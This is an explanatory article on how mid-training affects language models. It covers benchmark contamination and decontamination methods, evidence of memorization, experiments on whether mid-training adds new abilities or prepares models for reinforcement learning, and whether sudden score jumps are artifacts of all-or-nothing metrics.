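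A leak can be detectable even when it doesn't change the score. In most of these models, training on a single copy of the test set lowered the loss on its solutions below the minimum that the researchers estimated clean training could reach.

### Searching for shared wording

To find leaks, Ettinger and colleagues wrote a program called decon, which looks for n-grams, or sequences of n words, that a training document shares with a benchmark. It works in two steps:

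1. It takes n-grams at regular intervals from each document and looks them up in an index of n-grams from all the benchmarks.
2. Where it finds a match, it checks the neighbouring n-grams on both sides. If enough of them match too, it deletes the document.

Lena's question has 13 words, so it has nine sequences of five words. In an exact copy, all nine match. If someone changes 2,400 to 1,500, the five sequences that contain the number no longer match but the other four do, so whether the program removes this version depends on the threshold. The paraphrase in the table above shares no five-word sequence with the original, so the program would keep it.

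The team needed several attempts to match test questions against the training data. The first version missed SQuAD, a reading-comprehension test, because of an error in preparing the text. It also handled DROP badly because DROP pairs short questions with long passages. The team then matched questions, answers and passages separately, and gave most weight to the questions. For multiple-choice tests, they matched the full text of the answers instead of the letters.

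Many of the leaks were large. Some existing data sets contained complete validation or test sets, often with the original wording inserted into a template. Flan, for example, includes DROP's validation questions, which developers use for scoring because DROP's test set is secret.

The team then ran the full 100-billion-token mid-training on both the cleaned and the original data. Scores on DROP, SQuAD and MATH were noticeably lower with the cleaned data. That doesn't prove that the model had memorized answers, because the team removed training questions along with test questions, and the model may have scored lower because it had less practice. Other leaks made no difference to scores. The model scored close to zero on a set of LeetCode programming problems whether or not the leaked problems were in its training data, and it was already near the maximum on an easier, multiple-choice version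 of SQuAD.

The GSM8K score was higher with the cleaned data, although the original data contained the whole benchmark. Leaks can't explain the overall progress of the mid-training mixture either. The fifth trial mixture, the first to be cleaned, scored 57.1 on the mathematics composite, compared with 48.7 for the third. The team had also added better data between the two, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of cleaning, but the gain didn't depend on the material they removed.

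### The leak that lowered a score

The Marin project had already seen something similar with its 32-billion-parameter model. After pretraining on about 5.4 trillion tokens, the team annealed the model on another 1.07 trillion, of which 70% came from the pretraining mixture and 30% from selected sources. The annealed model did well on most tests but scored only 54.7 on GSM8K, about 22 points below the weakest model the team compared it with. The same model did much better with a different prompt layout.

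The team traced the problem to a file of GSM8K test questions in the mathematics data that the Allen Institute had released with OLMo 2. They had changed their software to skip the file, but their computers were still using a stored copy of the older version.

The leaked solutions were in the layout that the Allen Institute uses for its own tests. Marin's testing program used GSM8K's original layout, which repeats each calculation inside double angle brackets. Because the model had been trained on the same solutions without the brackets, it gave the bracketed text in the prompt a very low probability. The Marin team believes this mismatch made it answer badly. Training on the test questions had tied the model to one layout, a more harmful form of format familiarity.

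The team went back to the checkpoint before annealing and reran the stage with data from MegaMath instead of OLMo 2's math data. They also fixed the shuffling, which had tended to put related documents in the same batch, and added educational Python code partway through.

| Test | First run | Second run |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 54.7 | 69.1 |
| MATH | 10.4 | 15.3 |
| HumanEval | 29.3 | 42.7 |
| Average of 19 tests | 63.0 | 65.2 |

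The 14-point rise on GSM8K can't all be due to removing the leak. HumanEval rose almost as much, and the team had no reason to think that MATH, which rose by half, had leaked. Better shuffling and better data must have contributed. The strongest evidence for the team's explanation is that the first model's GSM8K score depended heavily on the prompt.

Ettinger and colleagues suggest that a mismatch in layout also explains their GSM8K result. This explanation is less convincing if their leaked copies came from the same OLMo 2 data, because those copies should have had the same layout as the institute's own prompts. A simpler possibility is that a few copies among 100 billion tokens had almost no effect, as Schaeffer and colleagues' results would suggest, and that the cleaned run scored higher by chance.

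### Tests with new questions

Outsiders can rarely search a model's training data. According to *Language model developers should report train-test overlap* (2024), the developers of only 9 of 30 language models had published enough to judge how much the training data overlapped with the tests. Outsiders can instead write questions that the model can't have seen.

Zhang, Da and colleagues did this for GSM8K in *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* (2024). They paid people to write 1,205 new problems, called GSM1k, and matched them to GSM8K in number of steps and size of answers. Annotators shown one new problem among four old ones picked it out 22% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. They also solved slightly more new problems than old ones in 15 minutes, so the new test was no harder.

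Some models scored up to 8% lower on the new problems than on GSM8K. The Phi and Mistral families scored lower on them at almost every size, while the leading models of the time showed little or no drop. Models that gave GSM8K's text a higher probability tended to have larger drops, which points to memorization. OLMo 2 came out too late for this comparison, but an 8% drop would account for less than a fifth of the 43 points its 7B version gained on GSM8K.

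GSM Symbolic, also from 2024, is a more direct check on OLMo 2 because it changes the numbers in GSM8K questions, which makes remembered answers wrong. In mid-training, the 7B model gained 29 points on the composite of GSM8K, MATH and GSM Symbolic, and 13.5 on MATH alone. If the composite is a plain average, GSM8K and GSM Symbolic together rose by about 73 points, of which GSM8K accounts for roughly 43 and GSM Symbolic for about 30. Memorized answers can't produce such a rise on GSM Symbolic, although memorized methods for particular types of problem could.

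The evidence of memorization is much stronger for Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) gave models the first 60% of each problem and checked whether they continued it word for word. The table shows the percentage of problems where they did. The LiveMathBench problems came out in May 2025, after the Qwen2.5 models.

| Test | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
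|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 54.6 | 21.2 | 3.8 |
| AMC | 42.2 | 33.7 | 0 |
| AIME 2024 | 20.0 | 13.3 | 0 |
| AIME 2025 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| LiveMathBench | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Qwen2.5-Math-7B also gave the correct final answer to 53.6% of the truncated MATH-500 problems, usually without enough information to work it out, compared with 2% on LiveMathBench. Completion tests can mislead because a model can sometimes reproduce a passage that wasn't in its training data, as *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On* reports. But that wouldn't explain why accuracy is so much lower on problems published after the model.

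Wu and colleagues then generated arithmetic problems from random numbers, which can't have leaked. Reinforcement learning with rewards given at random, regardless of whether answers were right, raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score on MATH-500 but brought no reliable gain on the new arithmetic problems. They conclude that the random rewards mainly helped the model recall memorized solutions. Memorization doesn't explain all of the model's math ability, since it also did better than Llama on newer problems. Alibaba hasn't published the training data, so the leaks could have come from ordinary web pages in pretraining as easily as from curated data added later.

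### The same problem in other words

Filters that match n-grams are still standard. Marin's current pipeline deletes any document that shares an exact sequence of 13 words with a benchmark. Held reports that this removed 13.66 billion tokens from a collection of about 25 trillion. Lena's question is 13 words long, so changing one number would get it past this filter.

Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026), in *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, searched for "semantic duplicates" that such filters miss. These are training examples that are worded differently from a test question but would teach a model enough to solve it. They converted all of Olmo 3's post-training data and a 1% sample of its earlier data into numerical vectors that represent meaning, found the closest matches to each test question, and had a language model judge the matches.

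The researchers found at least one duplicate for every problem in MBPP, a test of short Python functions, and for 76% of the problems in a harder set from the programming contest site CodeForces. One of the MBPP duplicates came from Olmo 3's mid-training data and, like the test problem, asked for a function that flattens a nested list. The decontamination method used for Olmo 3 would have removed 5.8% of the CodeForces duplicates and 0.1% of the MBPP ones. No other single method removed more than 6.5%.

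The researchers fine-tuned Olmo 3 on rewritten versions of half the questions in a test, with solutions written by a stronger model. On MuSR, which tests multi-step reasoning about long stories, accuracy rose from 66% to between 86% and 88%. It rose as much on the half they had not rewritten. Fine-tuning on texts that were only similar to the test barely helped. The score on another test of detective stories stayed flat, but Olmo 3 scored close to chance on it, so that test could hardly have shown a broader improvement.

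Adding duplicates at a more realistic rate also raised scores. The researchers estimated from MBPP, a set of simple Python exercises, that about 4 in 10,000 training examples duplicate any given test question. They fine-tuned three base models on 10,000 examples that included rewritten questions from half of MuSR at that rate. After ten passes, the models scored 10 to 11 points higher on the other half than models trained without those questions. For Olmo 3, more than half of the difference arose because the model trained without them got worse during training. Mid-training usually involves fewer passes and much more varied text, so the effect could be smaller there. The researchers also found no natural duplicates of MuSR questions in the data they searched, so the MBPP rate may be far too high for MuSR.

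Training on the rewritten MBPP questions raised accuracy from 46% to 54% on the unseen half of MBPP and from 55% to 67% on HumanEval. The gain on a different test suggests that the model learned to program more than it memorized answers. Flattening a nested list is a common programming exercise, so a filter strict enough to remove every duplicate of it would also remove material the model needs to learn Python.

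## Does mid-training give the model new abilities?

Mid-training probably teaches models some new skills, mainly in subjects that pretraining hardly covered. In full-sized models, though, experiments so far haven't clearly distinguished new skills from ones the model already had. The best-supported effect is that a mid-trained model gains more from later training.

### Three tests of a new ability

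Suppose a model fails the problem about Lena's hut before mid-training and solves it afterwards. Researchers can test whether it has learned something by giving it new problems, letting it try each problem many times, or giving the same later training to a copy that skipped mid-training.

Testing a model on new problems rules out memorized answers as the reason for its gains. If the problems are also unlike the training data, the test rules out habits that work on only one kind of question. OLMo 2 gained a few points on tests its developers hadn't targeted, which is mild evidence that its improvement doesn't come only from such habits. But success on new problems doesn't show when the model learned the skill, because mid-training may only have made an existing skill easier to use.

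Repeated attempts show whether the model could already solve a problem occasionally. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, then

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

A model that solves a problem on 1% of attempts has a 72% chance of solving it at least once in 128 attempts (pass@128). If a base model already does well at pass@128, mid-training has mostly made its good answers more frequent. A rise in pass@128 is harder to interpret. Raising the success rate per attempt from 0.01% to 1% lifts pass@128 from 1% to 72%, and people can reasonably disagree about whether a model that solved the problem once in 10,000 attempts already had the ability. Guessing also inflates pass@128. Answers to AIME problems are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 128 random guesses have a 12% chance of including the right one. On a four-option question, 16 guesses almost always include it. The test works best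 when a program checks the working as well as the answer.

Giving the mid-trained model and the comparison model the same further training removes differences in format and recent practice. If the mid-trained model's lead disappears, the further training may have revealed an ability both models already had, or it may have taught the ability to both. If the lead remains, the mid-trained model may have more skill or may just be easier to train.

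### Three explanations

One view is that mid-training mainly brings out abilities the model learned in pretraining. Based on the shares given earlier, Olmo 3 was trained on roughly 180 billion tokens of mathematics in pretraining and only about 19 billion more in mid-training, so it would be surprising if most of its mathematical ability came from mid-training. Qwen3's large gains from a single opening word also fit this view.

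A second view is that mid-training prepares the model for later tuning. Reinforcement learning can only reward answers that the model produces, so a model that almost never succeeds gets almost nothing to learn from. If mid-training raises the success rate slightly, it could make reinforcement learning much more effective, even if it hardly changes the model's score beforehand.

The third view is that mid-training teaches new skills. It uses the same next-token training as pretraining, often at a learning rate well above zero, on text with a much higher share of worked solutions. Olmo 3's pretraining mixture contained no deliberately added reasoning traces, so a habit such as checking an answer by a second method could well be new.

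The three views lead to different expectations:

| Test | Release | Preparation | New skills |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fresh problems | Higher scores | Perhaps no change until later training | Higher scores |
| Many attempts per problem | Little gain | Little gain | Clear gain |
| Same later training for all | Lead shrinks | Lead lasts or grows | Lead lasts |

Fresh problems therefore can't separate release from new skills, and equal later training can't separate preparation from new skills.

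### Improvements from random noise

Some of the most striking evidence for release comes from an experiment that involves no teaching at all. Gan and Isola (2026), in *Neural Thickets*, added small random numbers to all the weights of a trained model and tested the result. They defined the density of improvements as the probability that such a change raises the score s by at least a margin m:

δ(m) = P[s(θ + ε) ≥ s(θ) + m]

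Here θ is the original weights and ε is the noise. The density increased with model size across Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models from 0.5 to 32 billion parameters. Most of the improved versions did better on one task and worse on others.

Gan and Isola turned this into a training method. They generated up to 5,000 noisy versions of a model, kept the 50 that scored best on a small set of training problems, and combined their answers by vote. With the same training compute, this mostly matched or beat standard reinforcement learning on tasks in mathematics, code, writing and chemistry. The comparison somewhat favors the method, because the models trained with reinforcement learning usually gave a single answer and also improved with voting.

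The noise carries no information about mathematics, so the only information about the task comes from choosing which versions of the model to keep. Choosing the best of 5,000 conveys about 12 bits, and choosing the best 50 conveys about 400 bits, about as much as 50 characters of plain text. That is far too little to teach arithmetic, so the improved versions must rely almost entirely on what the model had already learned.

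Some of the gain comes only from format. Gan and Isola analyzed Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct's results on the 1,319 GSM8K test questions, using a strict checker that required the final number to follow a particular tag. The voting models scored 86.7%. On 19.0% of the questions, the original model had found the right number but written it in the wrong form. On another 12.3%, its number was wrong and the vote was right, which Gan and Isola count as better reasoning. The vote also missed 0.7% that the original had answered correctly. Format therefore accounts for about three fifths of the newly accepted answers. Some of the rest probably comes from voting, which can raise a score without improving the individual models.

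These results fit the release view but provide little evidence about which stage supplied the ability. Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct had been through all of its developer's training, including post-training. The method also improved the Olmo 3 7B base model, but only after mid-training. A better test would be to apply the method to Olmo 3 just before mid-training. If noise and selection recovered most of the 29 points that mid-training added on MATH, the evidence for the release view would be much stronger.

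The method also seems to have limits. It did nothing useful for models without pretraining and little for very small ones, and its gains leveled off as Gan and Isola tried more versions. They suggest that larger improvements may require moving further from the original weights. In a toy experiment, they trained small networks to continue curves. Networks trained on several kinds of curve had many useful variants near their original weights, while untrained networks had none. This suggests that the variety of pretraining data matters, and mid-training might still supply skills that pretraining left out.

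### Equal fine-tuning for models trained from scratch

To know what a model learned in each stage, researchers need to control all of its training. In *Midtraining Bridges Pretraining and Posttraining Distributions*, Liu, Neubig and Xiong (2026) trained models with 70 million to 1 billion parameters from scratch on 128 billion tokens. They trained the control models only on C4, a collection of web text. In the other runs, they replaced part of the web text with a specialized source from some point until the end of training. They then fine-tuned all the models on the same small data sets, such as 5,000 Python functions or the 7,500 GSM8K training problems, and measured the loss on held-out examples.

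The table shows results for the largest model. The last column is the loss on web text after fine-tuning on GSM8K. A higher loss means the model has forgotten more.

| Added source | Share of mixture | Python loss | GSM8K loss | Web loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 2.174 | 0.942 | 3.134 |
| Code | 20% | 1.888 | 0.927 | 3.158 |
| Mathematics | 12% | 2.175 | 0.851 | 3.018 |
| Flan instructions | 5% | 2.174 | 0.942 | 3.135 |
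| Better web pages | 20% | 2.175 | 0.943 | 3.137 |

Code data lowered the loss on code by 0.286, which means that the geometric mean probability the model gives to the correct next token rose by about a third. Mathematics data lowered the loss on mathematics by 0.091, which corresponds to a rise of about 10%. Flan made no difference to either loss, which is evidence against the idea that any practice with questions and answers helps.

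The lead remained after equal fine-tuning, as expected under both the preparation and new-skills views. Release doesn't explain the code result well, because the control model had seen little code and so had few hidden skills to release. But the experiment measured loss, and a model can assign higher probabilities to solutions without solving more problems. The "mid-training" was also unusually long. Code entered the mixture after 12.6 billion tokens and stayed for the remaining 90% of training. This was closer to a different pretraining mixture than to the last 1% or 2% of OLMo 2's training.

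By contrast, when Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues tuned all the models equally, using 80 times as many mathematics problems as Liu and colleagues, the newer models' lead on GSM8K almost disappeared. A lead that survives a little tuning may disappear after a lot of it, which would mean that mid-training reduces the tuning a model needs later but doesn't give it abilities it couldn't get otherwise. The MiniCPM results described earlier are mixed on this point.

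### Bridging and forgetting

Liu and colleagues explain their results as bridging, meaning that the added data lie between web text and the data used for fine-tuning. They measured how close two data sets are by comparing how often each token occurs:

closeness = 0.4 × cosine + 0.3 × Jaccard + 0.3 × JS

The first term compares the two data sets' token frequencies, the second is the share of distinct tokens that both use, and the third is a similarity score based on the Jensen–Shannon divergence between their frequency distributions. The "proximity advantage" of a mixture is its closeness to the fine-tuning data minus that of plain C4. This advantage had a correlation of 0.87 with the improvement after fine-tuning for the 70-million-parameter model, but the relationship was weaker in larger models.

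This measure ignores word order. Shuffling the words of every worked solution would destroy the reasoning but leave the score unchanged. The correlation may therefore show that models benefit from seeing a subject's vocabulary and notation early, which fits the idea that mid-training prepares the model better than the idea that it teaches new reasoning skills. The researchers chose token counts after a measure based on meaning gave implausible results for code, so the high correlation needs confirmation on other data.

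They also give a mathematical reason why bridging could reduce forgetting. Let P be the loss on pretraining text and T the loss on the fine-tuning data. For small enough steps with learning rate η, the rise in P during fine-tuning is at most

−η Σ (∇P · ∇T) + Lη(T₀ − T*)

The sum runs over the fine-tuning steps and is positive when the two gradients mostly point the same way, so that learning the new data also helps on the old. L measures how sharply P can curve. T₀ is the loss at the start of fine-tuning, and T* is the lowest possible loss. Mid-training on related data lowers T₀, which leaves less to learn and lowers the upper limit on forgetting, but a lower limit doesn't guarantee less forgetting. In the 1-billion-parameter model, the mathematics data lowered the web loss after GSM8K tuning, but the code data raised it slightly.

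How much specialized data a model could use depended on when training introduced it. In their two smallest models, Liu and colleagues varied the share of code from 10% to 80% and its starting point from about 12 to 105 billion tokens into training. A share of 80% gave the best result on Python when the code started early, but was clearly worse than 10% with the latest start. They think the models had become less able to adapt by then. The cosine schedule had lowered the learning rate to about a tenth of its peak, which would explain why late code helped less, but not why a large share did worse than a small one.

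Switching to a mixture that included web text also worked better than switching to code or mathematics alone. But the switch to the mixtures came tens of billions of tokens earlier, so the comparison doesn't show whether the web text or the earlier start made the difference.

### 27 billion more tokens for finished models

In a summary of their work for the ICML conference, Liu and colleagues list larger models and reinforcement learning among the open questions. Runwal, Agrawal and colleagues (2026) studied both in *PRISM*. They took seven finished base models from IBM, Meta, Mistral and NVIDIA and trained each on about 27 billion tokens of web text, mathematics, code, science and chat, including many reasoning traces. This training was in addition to whatever curated data the developers had already used.

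The table gives scores before and after this round. LiveCodeBench consists of recent programming problems.

| Model | AIME 2024 | MATH-500 | LiveCodeBench | GPQA-Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Granite-3.3 8B | 0.5 → 37.2 | 26.1 → 81.1 | 2.2 → 10.6 | 22.6 → 29.1 |
| Granite-4 Micro 3B | 16.1 → 27.2 | 50.4 → 79.4 | 0.2 → 10.9 | 21.6 → 34.3 |
| Granite-4-H Micro 3B | 7.1 → 33.7 | 30.2 → 82.7 | 0.6 → 15.5 | 20.9 → 32.7 |
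| Nemotron-H 8B | 2.1 → 19.2 | 49.5 → 76.6 | 1.2 → 13.0 | 4.2 → 32.0 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.0 → 28.9 | 1.7 → 70.7 | 0.0 → 10.2 | 26.9 → 24.1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.1 → 16.5 | 6.5 → 73.5 | 0.0 → 6.1 | 20.2 → 21.0 |
| Mistral Small 24B | 0.8 → 32.9 | 26.9 → 80.8 | 0.0 → 10.0 | 22.6 → 22.1 |

In their conference abstract, Runwal and colleagues report gains of about 17 to 30 points in mathematics and 6 to 10 in code for four of the models. The full paper's mathematics averages, which include MATH-500, rose by 34 to 41 points for the same four models.

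The AIME results are the best evidence for new skills. Runwal and colleagues also tested Granite-3.3 and Mistral Small on AIME 2026, a contest held after all their training had finished. At the start of reinforcement learning, the two mid-trained models solved about 33% and 30% of its problems. Before mid-training, both models had scored below 1% on the 2024 and 2025 contests. Leaked questions or a few lucky guesses can't explain this improvement.

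Other scores suggest that the models could do more before mid-training than the table implies. GPQA is a four-option test, so Nemotron-H's 4.2 is far below the 25 expected from guessing. Most of its 28-point gain must come from answering in an acceptable form. Granite-3.3 already scored 56.3 on the Open LLM Leaderboard's version of GSM8K, which puts solved examples in the prompt. Mid-training raised that to 74.2, removing 41% of its errors, compared with 74% on MATH-500.

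The measured effect of mid-training can depend heavily on the test conditions, as it did for Nemotron-H. Mid-training raised the model's MATH-500 score from 49.5 to 76.6 when each answer could use up to 32,000 tokens. In a separate analysis of 200 of these problems, where the model was asked to reason step by step within 7,680 tokens, the score fell from 66.6 to 61.6, and the typical answer grew from 452 tokens to 1,928. Runwal and colleagues suspect that the new tendency toward long reasoning interfered with shorter methods that already worked. The tighter limit may also have cut off some answers. These mixed results are hard to describe as a simple increase in mathematical ability.

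The gains also transferred little to other subjects. When the researchers trained Granite-3.3 on mathematics without code or science, its mathematics average rose from 9.0 to 36.4, but its code average rose by less than a point and its GPQA score fell from 22.6 to 17.3. In a test of training length, Granite-4 Micro gained 16 points in mathematics over 31.5 billion tokens, 14 of them in the first 10.5 billion. This early plateau is consistent with the model learning a way of working more than a large body of new mathematics.

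### Reinforcement learning with and without mid-training

Runwal and colleagues then trained several of the models with reinforcement learning. Their method, GRPO, has the model write 16 answers to a problem and compares each answer's reward r with the average for the group:

advantage = (r − mean) / standard deviation

Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and answers with a negative advantage less likely. If all 16 answers in a group are wrong and receive the same reward, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that problem. A model that succeeds 0.1% of the time gets at least one correct answer in 1.6% of its groups, compared with 81% for a model that succeeds 10% of the time.

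Without mid-training, reinforcement learning left Granite-3.3, Llama 3.1 and Mistral 7B close to zero on AIME. Granite-3.3 finished about 37 points lower in mathematics and 14 lower in code than its mid-trained version. Nemotron-H, also without mid-training, made moderate progress on AIME, perhaps because its pretraining had included more mathematics.

The choice of problems made this comparison harder for the models without mid-training. Runwal and colleagues selected problems based on how often the mid-trained Granite-3.3 solved them, and for mathematics they kept those it solved exactly once in 16 attempts. These problems were just easy enough for Granite-3.3 to solve occasionally, but far too hard for most of the models without mid-training. An easier set, or one that grew harder over time, might have narrowed the gap. The mid-trained models had also received 27 billion more tokens of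 training.

Mid-training raised the combined scores of Llama 3.1, Granite-3.3 and Mistral 7B on six tests from 7–11 to 21–29. After reinforcement learning, the best scores were 30–42. IBM Research's *How an extra training step can unlock AI's reasoning power* describes 29 to 42 points as the lead over models trained with reinforcement learning alone, but those figures are the final scores.

A comparison of two mid-training mixtures gives better evidence that mid-training prepares a model for reinforcement learning. One mixture contained mathematics and code, and the other added science. All the models in the table below then went through reinforcement learning on the same problems, including science problems.

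| GPQA-Diamond score | Llama 3.1 8B | Granite-3.3 8B | Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mid-trained without science | 19.5 | 19.0 | 16.0 |
| Mid-trained with science | 21.0 | 29.1 | 24.1 |
| Without science, after reinforcement learning | 24.8 | 35.7 | 28.3 |
| With science, after reinforcement learning | 36.0 | 51.5 | 41.8 |

For Llama 3.1, the science data made a difference of only 1.5 points at first, and both versions scored below chance. After the same reinforcement learning, the difference was 11 points, so a test given right after mid-training would have shown very little of it. This fits the preparation view, but the model may equally have learned some science that it couldn't yet express in a multiple-choice answer. Giving the model repeated attempts can't settle the question on a four-option test, because guessing would eventually produce the right answer.

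For Granite-3.3, much of the apparent benefit of science data may have been protection against damage from the rest of the mixture. The version without any mid-training ended only about 5 points lower in science than the version mid-trained with science data, which puts it at about 46. The version mid-trained on mathematics and code scored much lower, at 35.7. The Llama and Mistral models without mid-training, however, got worse at GPQA during reinforcement learning.

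### How far the weights move

Runwal and colleagues also compared how much each stage changed the weights. In Granite-3.3, mid-training moved the weights by a distance equal to 17.5% of their original size, and reinforcement learning moved them by 0.03%, about 580 times less. Mid-training changed over 90% of individual weights by more than 1%, while reinforcement learning changed about 5% of them by that much. This difference doesn't by itself show that mid-training builds abilities and reinforcement learning only adjusts them.

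The training settings could produce the same contrast. With the optimizer used here, each step moves a weight by at most roughly the learning rate. Summed over all steps, the learning rates come to about 0.69 in mid-training and 0.00025 in reinforcement learning, a difference of more than 2,000 times. The weights were therefore likely to move much farther in mid-training, whatever the models learned.

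Mid-training Granite-3.3 with and without science data moved its weights almost equally far but in different directions (the cosine similarity between the two changes was only 0.52, where 1 would mean the same direction). Reinforcement learning also changed about as many weights, by about as much, whether or not mid-training came first, but the results were very different. The starting point clearly matters, which fits the view that mid-training prepares the model for reinforcement learning. But it could also matter because mid-training gave the model new skills to build on, and this evidence can't distinguish between the two explanations.

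### Problems longer than any in pretraining

*On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models* (Zhang, Neubig and Yue, 2025) avoids the uncertainty about earlier training by using only data generated for the study. Each problem describes a network of quantities in a setting such as a zoo or a school, and its difficulty is the number of arithmetic operations needed to solve it. For example, a problem that gives four lions and twice as many elephants, then asks for the total, takes two operations.

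In one study, researchers pretrained a 100-million-parameter model on 10 billion tokens of problems with 2 to 10 operations. Within 128 attempts (pass@128), the model could then solve almost all such problems, some with 11 to 14 operations, and practically none with 15 to 20. An answer counted only if every intermediate quantity had the right value and came from the right inputs. This makes pass@128 a much stronger test here than on AIME, because the model can't pass by guessing the final number.

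Zhang and colleagues first used reinforcement learning without mid-training. On problems of up to 10 operations, it raised pass@1 but never pass@128, so the model only became more consistent. Training on problems with 11 to 14 operations, which were just within the model's reach, also raised pass@128 on problems with 15 to 20, longer than any it had trained on. The model learned little from problems that were too hard from the start.

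They then divided a fixed amount of computation between mid-training and reinforcement learning, mostly on problems with 11 to 14 operations. To compare costs, they counted the passes through the model. A token of ordinary training costs about 6 units of computation per parameter. In reinforcement learning, a token costs 2 units to generate, 2 to check against a reference copy of the model and 6 for the update, or 10 in total. N problems with r answers of L tokens each therefore cost as much as

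T = (10/6) × N × r × L

tokens of mid-training. With 1,024 problems per step, 6 answers to each and 2,048 tokens for a problem and its answer, one step equals about 21 million tokens. The formula uses the maximum length, so it overstates the cost of reinforcement learning if many answers are shorter. The description of the main experiment also pairs 1 billion tokens of mid-training with 100 steps of reinforcement learning, which would equal 2.1 billion. The additional runs at several matched budgets are a safer guide.

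In those runs, the best division depended on the test:

| Operations | Measure | Best use of computation |
|---|---|---|
| 11 to 14 | pass@1 | 80% mid-training, 20% reinforcement learning |
| 15 to 20 | pass@1 | 20% mid-training, 80% reinforcement learning |
| 15 to 20 | pass@128, budget of 4.2 billion tokens | 20% mid-training, 80% reinforcement learning |
| 15 to 20 | pass@128, 8.4 billion or more | Reinforcement learning only |

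Mid-training was most useful for problems like those it contained. On the longest problems, a small amount of it helped when computation was scarce, but with more computation the model reached the highest pass@128 without it. These results support the preparation view, with mid-training as a way to use less computation to get the model to the point where reinforcement learning works. They also show that solving longer problems, the clearest new ability in any of these experiments, doesn't depend on mid-training. However, the base model could already solve some problems with 11 to 14 operations. If it had solved none of them, reinforcement learning alone would have had no correct solutions to reward.

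In a related experiment, Zhang and colleagues pretrained models on problems about zoos with up to 20 operations, along with varying amounts of two-operation problems about schools. They then used reinforcement learning on both settings. The models failed to learn longer school problems when the pretraining data contained no school problems or only 0.1%. With just 1%, they could solve even those with 20 operations. The simple problems had taught the models the vocabulary of the new setting, and during reinforcement learning they combined it with methods learned from the zoo problems. The experiment varied pretraining, but a mid-training mixture could supply the 1% in the same way. Testing the models on long school problems before reinforcement learning would probably have shown little benefit from the added data.

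## Is the jump sudden, or does it only look sudden?

Much of the apparent suddenness comes from how people plot and score the results. But controlled experiments have found real thresholds, with small models learning almost none of a set of facts until those facts made up a large enough share of the training text. It is unclear whether the gains of a full-sized model such as OLMo 2 involve a threshold, because the smallest amount of targeted mathematics its developers tried already produced nearly the whole gain.

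### Three kinds of jump

A score can jump during a single model's training, across runs with different amounts of curated data, or across models of different sizes. The rise can be sharp in one of these comparisons and gradual in another.

OLMo 2 7B's rise looks sudden mainly because mid-training was so short compared with pretraining. On a chart 20 centimeters wide that covers 4 trillion tokens of pretraining, a run of 50 billion tokens takes up 2.5 millimeters, so any rise within it looks vertical. But at about 4.2 million tokens per step, that run had about 12,000 steps, enough for scores to climb slowly. Walsh and colleagues give scores for the start and end of the stage, which don't show how quickly the scores rose in between. Where developers did measure scores along the way, the rise took time. Soofi S's GPQA score climbed gradually, and Granite-4 Micro's gain in mathematics was spread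 over billions of tokens.

The timing of the rise is also easy to explain, because the developers changed the data and the learning rate just before it. In this respect, the rise differs from an ability that appears midway through training while the training setup stays the same.

### What all-or-nothing scoring does

A GSM8K answer counts only if the final number is right, so one slip can spoil it. Suppose that a problem needs n independent steps and the model gets each one right with probability q. Then

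score = qⁿ

On a four-step task, raising the per-step success rate q from 0.5 to 0.6 lifts the score from 6% to 13%, while raising it from 0.8 to 0.9 lifts the score from 41% to 66%. The second increase adds almost four times as many points, although the improvement per step is the same.

Under the same formula, accuracy per step is the fourth root of the score. OLMo 2 7B's rise from 24.1 to 67.5 therefore corresponds to a rise in accuracy per step from about 0.70 to 0.91. The table shows the same calculation for all four models.

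| Model | Accuracy per step before | Accuracy per step after | Step errors removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1B | 0.43 | 0.81 | 68% |
| 7B | 0.70 | 0.91 | 69% |
| 13B | 0.78 | 0.93 | 68% |
| 32B | 0.87 | 0.94 | 57% |

By this measure, mid-training helped the three smaller models about equally. It removed a smaller share of wrong answers for the 1B model than for the others, but that may only be because the 1B model started with more errors per step.

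These figures are illustrations, since real problems vary in length and errors aren't independent. Some failures also affect the whole answer, for example when the scoring program can't find the final number. If mid-training fixed many of those, the 7B model's accuracy per step was already above 0.70.

Still, the effect of OLMo 2's bare calculations is direct evidence that steps became more reliable, although the calculations made up only about 0.02% of a 50-billion-token mixture. Walsh and colleagues don't report how much this data added to the score. If it had raised accuracy per step from 0.70 to 0.80, the formula would give a score of 41% instead of 24%.

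For the 7B model, this kind of scoring roughly doubles the gain, from 21 points per step to 43 points per answer, but doesn't make it much more abrupt. Halfway through the per-step improvement, the model would score 42%, close to the 46% expected if the score rose in a straight line. The 1B model's curve bends more. At the same point it would score 15%, compared with 24% on a straight line, so steady per-step progress would look like a slow start followed by a surge.

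### The case that metrics create jumps

The wider debate about sudden abilities began with model size. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) called an ability emergent if larger models have it and smaller ones don't, so that nobody could predict it by extrapolating from the smaller ones. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci, 2025) gives the example of three-digit addition, where a model with 6 billion parameters got 1% of the sums right, one with 13 billion got 8%, and one with 175 billion got 80%.

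In 2023, Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, argued that many such jumps come from the choice of metric. They start from the observation that the loss per token falls smoothly as models grow. The probability p of a correct token therefore rises smoothly too. If all L tokens of an answer must be right, then

accuracy ≈ p^L

This is the same formula as for reasoning steps, with tokens in place of steps. If each sum in the addition example has three digits to get right, the three scores correspond to per-digit accuracies of 0.22, 0.43 and 0.93. That is a fairly steady increase, given that the largest model is 13 times the size of the middle one.

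Schaeffer and colleagues tested the argument on GPT-3 models doing multiplication and addition. Accuracy jumped with model size when only exact answers counted. When they scored the same outputs by the number of wrong tokens, the improvement was smooth. They also found that small tests can hide weak abilities. A model that solves one problem in 1,000 has an 82% chance of scoring zero on a 200-question test. With more test problems, even the smallest GPT-3 models scored above chance.

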